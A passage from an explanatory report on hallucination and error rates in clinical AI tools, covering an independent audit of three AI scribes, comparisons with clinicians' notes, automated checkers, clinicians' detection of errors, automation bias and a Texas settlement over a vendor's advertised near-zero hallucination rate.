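| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence also ranked first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of verification. On 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence users, its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points.

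These results are physicians' preferences, not hallucination rates. The physicians took a median of about two minutes to rate a pair of answers on all five qualities, which is too little time to look up many claims. Length also influenced their ratings. Each system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was for the quality of its sources, but the physicians in the main analysis could not see the citations and could judge sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline.

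OpenEvidence also collected the data and ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues are independent of the company and kept the systems' identities hidden during the analysis. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

Other studies have had different results. Feng and colleagues discuss one in which 12 reviewers at a single institution rated general models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The questions in that study came from an organisation's ChatGPT account. In both studies, the kind of tool the questions came from performed best, perhaps because doctors take different questions to different tools.

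In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, reviewers who did not know which system had written each answer rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified as a medical device in the EU. AMBOSS reports in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that the tool it sells beat OpenEvidence on a test from Stanford and Harvard based on real consultation cases.

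Few of these comparisons report hallucinations separately. One that does, *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, used 50 cancer scenarios and older models. Reviewers found hallucinations in 5.3% of the answers from each of two specialist systems, HopeAI and Myelo, and in 3.3% to 10.0% of those from three general models. A specialist tool can still be more useful without hallucinating less if its answers are more complete. Reviewers rated 74% of HopeAI's answers as mostly or fully comprehensive, compared with 36% for o1-preview, the general model with the fewest hallucinations.

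### The same model with and without retrieval

None of these product comparisons can show how much retrieval itself helps. Feng and colleagues gave all three general models web search, so they compared one retrieval system with others. The products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and document collections.

The better evidence comes from experiments that keep the same model and change the context it receives. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, researchers used GPT-5 to assign procedure codes to reports of brain-tumour operations, using five set-ups that supplied different context. GPT-5 produced 105 and 51 hallucinations in two of them, but only eight, six and two in the others. Some were codes that do not exist, and others were real codes that GPT-5 had misinterpreted. The task is unusually favourable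 because a complete list of valid codes exists.

Web search had a similarly large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, as did package inserts in the outpatient prescription test. Most of the remaining errors in the prescription test involved drug interactions, for which the model may have to combine facts from two inserts.

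## An independent audit of three AI scribes

Most published error rates for AI scribes come from the companies that sell them. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published an audit of three commercial scribes that they had no part in making. They work at Composo, which makes tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers believe scribes need more testing. But they released the instructions they gave to the reviewing models and the transcript evidence for every error they reported. They call the products Scribes A, B and C and will not identify them.

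### How the audit worked

The audit used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians talking to actors who played patients, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and 30 of those contained traps, meaning details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C listened to the audio and wrote one note per consultation. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes, each with a different template. This produced 565 notes.

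Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a plan recorded as already carried out, and in the twelfth it looked for any other kind. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated their importance. Dropping those of low importance left 5,898.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reviewed each candidate with the full note and transcript. They were instructed to reject a candidate if they were uncertain or could defend rejecting it, for instance because the note only paraphrased the transcript, made a justified inference or followed a normal convention of medical writing. The two models agreed on rejecting 4,663 candidates and upholding 423. GPT-5.4 decided the remaining 812 and upheld 195, bringing the total upheld to 618, or about one candidate in ten.

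The 618 findings include repeats, because several passes could report the same mistake. When a model grouped together findings that the same correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A simpler method, which grouped findings with similar wording, gave between 352 and 529.

The main result counts notes, so repeats don't affect it. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. The traps did not inflate this rate, since the scenarios Fox and colleagues wrote had fewer failures than the recorded British consultations or the American visits. Without those scenarios, the rate would be 36.8%.

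The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Scribe A's lower rate doesn't prove it is the best product, because it worked from a transcript and so could not mishear anything. Some of B and C's errors looked like mishearing. One note listed cetirizine, an allergy tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream, and another recorded a temperature of 13.7°C when the patient had said 37°C.

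### What was wrong with the notes

The verified failures include omissions, so 31.3% is not a hallucination rate. Fox and colleagues divide the findings as follows:

| Type of failure | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement, such as an incorrect dose or date | 207 | 33.5% |
| Added content that the consultation did not contain | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
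| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% |

Wrong statements and added content both count as hallucinations, and together they make up 62.8% of the findings. The paper doesn't give the share of notes with at least one hallucination, but it reports that 15.4% of notes had an omission. At least 15.9% of notes must therefore have had another kind of failure, and the share with a hallucination is probably between about 16% and 31%.

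The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might withhold aspirin from the patient during a heart attack.

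The scribes also invented names and sexes for patients. When a man introduced himself as John Smith, one scribe described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Another named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the real name was inaudible. The scribes should have abstained in these cases. The auditors did not count how often the scribes abstained, so these examples show that the products sometimes fill gaps, but not how often.

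A hospital's own system would usually supply the patient's name and sex, and a scribe connected to it would also have the date of the visit. The three products had no patient record. When one patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", a scribe worked out the date from the day of the test and wrote "August 9, 2026". Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate, which fell to 27.3% without the invented identities and to 24.8% without the dates as well. The fall was fairly small because 140 of the 177 affected notes also had other errors.

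A scribe connected to a patient record could have a rate above or below 24.8%. The record might prevent other errors too, such as misspelled drug names, but it could introduce new ones if its medication list were out of date.

Scribes B and C produced all the physical examinations recorded after telephone calls, including the one that described a rash. These examinations account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. The other consultations had no reliable labels showing which took place by telephone, so nobody can calculate the rate of this error.

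The scribes also recorded plans as completed. A clinician asked reception to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the scribe recorded that the ECG had been done in clinic that day. In another case, the clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics and the scribe listed both as prescribed.

One failure did not fit any category in the published classifications. A clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". Two of the products made this mistake, but in only one consultation. A check that only looked for matching words could easily miss it, because the clinician did mention the splint.

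Of the 617 findings with a severity grade, 476 (77%) were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The proportion among all scribe errors is probably lower, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial ones.

### How the review instruction changed the result

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 candidate errors, with the same evidence and settings. The new instructions told it to act like an informal reviewer reading a note before signing it, and to uphold any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

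| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient towards candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Claude Opus 5 reversed 902 of its earlier rejections and none of its earlier acceptances. The average number of findings per note rose from 1.2 under the original procedure to 8.9.

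The choice of model also mattered. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found failures in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. Using both models and a tiebreaker gave almost the same result as Claude Opus 5 alone.

The instruction affected the reviewers' decisions much more for some types of error than for others. They upheld only 4.3% of the complaints about text in the wrong section under the strict procedure, but 88.5% with the lenient instruction. Misplaced text is easier to excuse than a wrong dose, because reviewers following the strict procedure could usually argue that the information was still in the note.

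No outside standard determines which problems should count, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true failure rate. Augnito's measured hallucination rate likewise depended on whether reasonable inferences counted as supported. Fox and colleagues also cite another vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

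A company could therefore report a much lower hallucination rate by changing how its reviewers judge the notes, without improving the scribe. To show that new training or instructions helped, it has to judge the notes from before and after by the same standard. The standard also affects any claim that a scribe makes no errors, because a product could pass every strict review and still produce notes with several mistakes that a clinician would want to correct.

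The strict instruction also affects the balance between hallucinations and omissions. Across the whole audit, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can check whether a fact appears in the transcript by reading it, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. Of 40 rejected omissions examined more closely, ten involved facts that appeared elsewhere in the note.

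In earlier audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% in this audit. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference largely to their strict review. But omissions were only 31.1% of the candidate errors in the sample before any review, so much of the difference must come from how Claude Opus 5 searched for errors. People reading a transcript may find more missing facts than the model does.

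### The clinicians' checks and other limits

Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician who wasn't involved in the study agreed with all 12.

The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated as highly important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. The full audit had 1,697 such candidates. If clinicians would uphold most of them, Fox and colleagues missed many failures that matter in practice.

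Another possibility is that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error. Between them, the two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, and the samples included no invented errors to test this. Giving several clinicians the same items, including some invented errors, would provide better evidence.

The search for candidates may also have missed errors. Claude Opus 5 dismissed 7,780 of its own suggestions as unimportant, and nobody checked those dismissals. The procedure ran only once, so its results don't show how much the count would change in a second run.

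All the consultations were acted, simulated or scripted, and all were in English. Real consultations are often longer and less orderly. The products did not show version numbers, and the software may have changed between June 2026, when Fox and colleagues collected 121 of the notes, and August, when they collected the rest. A hospital can't tell whether the version it uses is the one audited, but it could run the same procedure on its own scribe. Finding and reviewing the errors in all 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees.

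### How people's notes compare

The audit included no clinician-written notes, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than people do. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, compared more products in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They gave recordings of five acted primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

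The raters scored each note on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination, for a maximum of 50 points. The clinicians' notes had higher average scores in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where the clinicians scored 43.8 and the scribes 20.3. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that when the speakers wore masks, the clinicians scored 42.2 and the scribes 34.8. In the two cases with accented speech, the differences were not statistically significant.

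The scribes trailed physicians most in thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale, according to HealthDay (2026). *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) reports a gap of 0.9 points for freedom from hallucination. These ratings do not measure how many notes contained a hallucination. The results for the noisy recording suggest that poor audio was a large part of the problem, which better instructions for writing the note would do little to fix.

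The comparison also favoured the clinicians, who wrote their notes outside the normal pressures of a clinic. According to Federal Practitioner, the researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting results for individual vendors, so a good scribe may have done much better than the average. In September, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported that the department still planned to expand its use of the technology.

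A small Australian study had nearly the opposite result. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, tested four scribes on four acted consultations and compared their notes with those of the general practitioners who conducted them. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the scribes' averaged between 40 and 45. With only 20 notes, the overall difference was not statistically significant. The doctors had to run the consultation as well as document it, which may explain why they did worse than the clinicians in the Veterans study.

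The doctors' notes also came second from last for freedom from hallucination. The raters marked notes down for anything they could not verify from the consultation. One doctor said "let's get some blood tests done" but listed specific tests in the note. Another recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. A doctor can legitimately add details like these from professional knowledge, but the raters counted them as hallucinations whoever wrote the note. Agreement among the three raters was also poor on this measure, so the ranking may be unreliable.

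Other comparisons are mixed too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial with 18 pairs of outpatient notes, the AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, but the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

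The most useful comparison for hallucinations comes from the scribe company Suki. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. Suki's software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who had not met the patient wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers then read both notes without knowing their origin and answered yes or no to whether hallucinated content had caused any inaccuracies.

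The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, which makes the AI notes about one and a half times as likely to contain one. This difference is more informative than either rate alone because the reviewers used the same question for both. The result is unfavourable to Suki, so bias towards its own product is less of a concern. But only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes, so a few careless or careful writers could have changed the human rate considerably.

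The 31% happens to match the failure rate that Fox and colleagues found, but they counted omissions and required much stronger evidence for each error.

Despite the hallucinations, Suki's reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. They rated the AI notes more thorough but less concise. A general preference for a scribe's notes is therefore poor evidence that the notes contain fewer false statements.

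*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe in everyday use at the University of California, Davis. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used it to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed notes and hallucinations in 11.5%.

The audit separately counted "accidental inclusions", which appeared in 9.3% of notes. These were errors in recording something that someone had really said, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. They are also hallucinations if the term covers any statement that the consultation doesn't support. By that definition, between 11.5% and 20.8% of notes contained a hallucination, depending on how many had both kinds of error.

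The physicians knew what had happened in the consultation, including anything the microphone missed. But they were volunteers judging notes about their own patients, usually several hours later, and the study did not compare the notes with recorded transcripts. They could easily have forgotten a detail or overlooked a small change.

In 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%), the auditors found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed diabetes as a condition the patient had. Nine notes had a hallucination this serious. If the assessed notes were typical, about 190 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such a hallucination.

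Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited, but these figures do not show how many of the hallucinations the physicians removed.

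## Catching what remains: software checkers and signing clinicians

The audit of three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of their notes, but no clinician had reviewed those notes. Some vendors run a software checker on the draft before the clinician sees it, so that the clinician has fewer errors to find.

### How a checker tests a draft

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an August 2025 white paper from the American scribe company Abridge, describes the company's checker. In one example, a clinician asks about medication for depression. The patient says "Prozac I think?" and then corrects the name to Lexapro, but the draft note records that the patient has been taking Prozac for the last two years.

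Like Nabla's fact check, such a checker splits the sentence into claims and looks for evidence of each in the transcript. The transcript supports the depression and the two years. A checker that stopped at the word "Prozac" would wrongly find support for the drug too, so it must also read the correction that follows. One of the audited notes contained this kind of error. It included a thumb spica that the clinician had mentioned and immediately decided against.

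Next, the checker labels each claim. Abridge uses five labels:

- directly supported
- a reasonable inference, such as "diabetes" when the conversation covered only metformin and HbA1c
- a questionable inference, which is plausible but which most clinicians would not make with confidence
- unmentioned
- contradicted

When Abridge's detector finds an unsupported claim, it passes the claim and its reasoning to a second system, which rewrites the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm before the clinician sees the draft. Rewriting can introduce a new error, and deleting a true claim creates an omission. A product could instead flag the claim and let the clinician decide, but that takes the clinician's time, and people tend to ignore flags that are usually wrong.

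### Abridge's detection rate

Abridge trained its detector on more than 50,000 examples, some from public collections and some from clinical conversations and notes. It then tested it on a set of over 10,000 realistic encounters, which contains claims from clinical notes and altered versions that the conversation doesn't support. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

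Abridge, the vendor, ran this evaluation on its own test set. If it altered the claims in similar ways for training and testing, the detector may have learned to recognise the alterations, and could do worse on errors a scribe makes by itself. GPT-4o is also several generations old and had no special training for the task.

The white paper gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the 97% is hard to interpret. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a language model look for errors in 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled. With one prompt, it caught 87.8% of the texts containing an error. When they also asked it to check that the text was complete, it caught 96.8%, almost the same as Abridge's figure, but it also flagged 72.9% of the texts without an error, up from 52.8%. It had not become any better at telling the two kinds of text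 apart. When the researchers limited false alarms to 10%, their best simple checker caught only 51.3% of the texts with errors. Abridge's detector had an easier task, because it could compare each text with a transcript and the checkers in this study could not.

Most sentences in a note are correct, so even a checker with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Tortus's doctors marked 1.47% of sentences as hallucinations, or about 15 in 1,000. A checker that caught 97% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 985 would raise about 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Abridge has a second system to dismiss false alarms but doesn't report how often it succeeds.

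An independent figure comes from a 2026 benchmark by Chung and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite in their scribe audit. The best version of a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. That is close to clinician agreement, but the checker still disagreed on about one statement in 15, or four in a summary of 60. As with the detector in the Mount Sinai chart study, overall agreement can also be high even when a checker misses a large share of the errors, if most statements are correct.

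### Facts missing from the note

A claim-by-claim checker tests only the claims a note contains, so it can miss a fact that was left out. Fox and colleagues measured this weakness with 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete by the researchers' standard, and the other was identical except for a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

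The researchers could not use clinicians' notes unchanged as the correct versions, because all 98 clinician-written reference notes they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match.

They then tested eight simple checkers, which read the transcript and the note and gave a verdict or a score. A checker that guessed would rank the flawed note below the correct version half the time, counting ties as half. The eight did so in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with a missing fact. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a flag was little evidence that a fact was missing. A similar checker used in a product from Composo, the researchers' own company, also did little better than chance on omissions.

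Asking eight times instead of once, or rewording the question, barely helped. Reversing the direction of the check did help. The software first lists the important facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. A system built this way caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A model given the same procedure in a single long prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

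The result also depends on how the software combines its findings. If a transcript has 38 important facts, leaving one out of the note lowers the share present in the note by less than three percentage points, which is easily lost in normal variation. The 24.6% came from a rule that flagged a note whenever any critical fact was missing.

Both methods did badly when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, such as when the assessment referred to a finding omitted from the examination. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such omissions, and the critical-fact rule caught none. The single prompt's threshold also failed on notes from commercial scribes, where it would have flagged 44% of the notes in which the audit had verified no error.

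### What a detector can learn from examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves what software can learn about hallucinations from different kinds of examples. In the paper, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of all statements a language model can produce. The model is free of hallucinations if everything in G is also in K.

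The detector has a list of possible versions of K, but the list does not identify the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any version of K on its list. After each true statement it receives, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its verdicts are right.

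Suppose every statement has the form "the vaccine still protects after n years". Protection may last for any finite number of years, or it may be permanent. A model outputs the statement for every n, which is a hallucination unless protection is permanent. A detector given only the true statements for years one to ten can't determine whether the statement for year eleven is also true.

More examples do not remove the doubt. An adversary can repeat the statement for year one until the detector declares a hallucination, which it must eventually do because protection might last only one year. The adversary then adds the statement for year two, repeats it until the detector declares a hallucination again, and does the same for every later year. The full list describes permanent protection, so the model was right and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

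The general theorem is that a detector can succeed with correct examples alone exactly when software could work out from those examples which version of K is real. To prove one direction, the detector identifies K and then checks the model's statements against it one by one, looking for a false one. For the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues list the possible versions of K and run the detector on each as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any version that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out any version that contains a false one. From some point on, the first version on the list that passes both tests is the real K.

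Identifying K is known to be impossible for most collections of possible versions. The paper's illustration of this, sets of multiples such as all even numbers or all multiples of three, is mistaken, because the smallest number in each set identifies the set and eventually appears among the examples. The error does not affect the theorem.

Labelled errors change the result. If the detector receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false, it can succeed for any countable collection of versions, meaning any that can be put in a numbered list. It checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false, and if so, the model hallucinates. In the vaccine example, if protection ends after ten years, the statement about year eleven eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector finds that the model can produce it.

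This supports training checkers on known errors as well as correct notes, as Abridge did. But the theorem does not guarantee a reliable clinical checker. It assumes every label is correct and sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong and how many labelled errors are enough. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular sentence is wrong.

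The negative result is equally limited. A scribe's checker can compare each claim with the transcript of the consultation, so it does not have to learn all medical truth from examples. It can still get that comparison wrong, but this theorem does not show that it must.

### What clinicians catch

Clinicians sometimes miss most of the hallucinations they are supposed to find. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

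Clinicians who have more experience or who know the patient might do better. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They noticed omissions about as often as wrong statements, so people may not share the software's difficulty in detecting missing facts.

A trial in a children's emergency department tested doctors' review of AI drafts in real care. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a conventional discharge document or one drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

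Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined the child may notice an invented symptom, but a wrong expansion is harder to notice because the doctor wrote the abbreviation and may read the intended meaning into it.

Of these 44 hallucinations, 20 remained after review, or about one for every three AI-drafted documents. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records seriously consequential. But the study included only 58 AI-drafted documents, so the true share with a serious discrepancy could be as high as 5%.

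Records of edits from everyday use can show that clinicians revise AI drafts before signing them, but not what they miss. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with final notes at University of California hospitals and clinics. Across 62,811 note sections, clinicians removed about 216,000 sentences and added 166,000. They also added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, for example by changing "likely" to "possibly".

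### Following wrong advice

Checking is harder when the software gives advice, because the reader has to judge the conclusion as well as the facts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. A trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, measured this bias in 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

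The physicians with the faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. On the main measure, which also scored reasoning, they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had correct advice in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given faulty advice got only about 62% of the other three right. They still rejected or ignored the wrong advice more often than not.

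Ashoo concludes from the trial that AI training made no difference, but the trial can't show this because everyone in it had received the training. It also had no group working without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better on their own.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

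| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. Reading mammograms is a different task from checking a note, but the study suggests that inexperience alone may not explain the poor results in *npj Digital Medicine*.

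Physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own opinion, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A clinician who uses a scribe was at least present at the consultation, whereas one who opens an AI summary of an unfamiliar patient's record has no independent view to compare it with.

Software can direct a reader's attention to the doubtful parts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between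 1.4 and 13.9. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped.

### Combining a checker and a reader

If a checker misses a share c of the hallucinations in a draft, a reader misses a share r, and their misses are independent, then both miss a share c × r. The table shows how many of 1,000 hallucinations would remain at some of the detection rates from these studies.

| | No checker | Checker catches 82% | Checker catches 97% |
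|---|---|---|---|
| No reader | 1,000 | 180 | 30 |
| Reader catches 15.8% | 842 | 152 | 25 |
| Reader catches 55% | 455 | 82 | 14 |

The 55% is the overall rate from the children's emergency department, where clinicians corrected 24 of 44 hallucinations. If Abridge's 97% held in everyday use, the checker would catch most of the hallucinations. But the product of the two miss rates can't reach zero unless the checker or the clinicians catch every hallucination, and adding a third imperfect check would only reduce it further.

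The assumption of independence is usually too optimistic, because some errors are hard for both software and clinicians to catch. In the emergency department results, clinicians missed 4 of the 22 unsupported additions and 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations. Suppose a checker had first caught 90% of the additions but only 40% of the wrong abbreviations, perhaps because it counted the abbreviation in the record as support for the wrong expansion. It would have missed 35% of the 44 errors overall. If its misses were independent of the clinicians', 35% of the 20 errors they missed would remain, or 7. Counting each type separately gives 0.4 additions and 9.6 abbreviations, or 10 in total, which is over 40% more.

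In the worst case, the clinician would catch only errors that the checker has already removed, and so would add nothing. But a checker that is good at spotting wrong doses and a clinician who remembers what the patient did not say could together do better than the multiplication suggests.

Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of errors once a checker is in use. If nearly every draft is correct, they have less reason to read closely, much as the radiologists learned to trust the system from its first ten suggestions. With a checker that catches 97% of hallucinations, a drop in the clinicians' detection rate from 55% to 15.8% would raise the number that both miss from 14 to 25 in every 1,000 hallucinations. A hospital can measure this drop by planting known errors in test drafts and counting how many remain in the signed notes.

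Any checker that relies on the transcript will miss a drug name that speech recognition got wrong, because the transcript contains the same error. The clinician may miss it too if the wrong drug is plausible. One audited note, for example, listed cetirizine, a plausible treatment for itchy skin, instead of the skin cream Cetraben.

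## Claims of near-zero rates: Pieces Technologies and the Ontario audit

Some hallucinations usually remain in a draft even after a software checker and a clinician have reviewed it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, nevertheless advertised a hallucination rate close to zero. Its software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

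### The advertised rate and the settlement

Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company promised the software would write clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A hospital that believed both claims would have had little reason to read the drafts closely.

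In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. In the press release, his office called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have deceived hospitals. The office did not give its own error rate or explain how it reached this conclusion. The case concerned advertising and fell under the state's consumer protection law, so Texas did not have to decide what hallucination rate would be safe.

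Pieces agreed to tell customers what its accuracy figures mean or, as Kelley Drye explains, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also make sure hospital staff understand how much they should rely on the product. The agreement lasts five years, according to the HIPAA Journal.

The company told the journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the Attorney General's office of misrepresenting the agreement. No court examined the evidence, so the settlement does not show what the true rate was.

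The advertised rate has no unit in the press release. Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, up to 54 summaries would be affected. If the unit was a single fact, and each summary contained about 60 facts, as in the Mount Sinai chart study, the same rate would allow about 3,200 severe hallucinations.

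### How many cases such a claim needs

Suppose a company reviews n summaries, chosen at random, and finds no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

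A much smaller review can prove very little even when it finds nothing. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised limit, a review of 10,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

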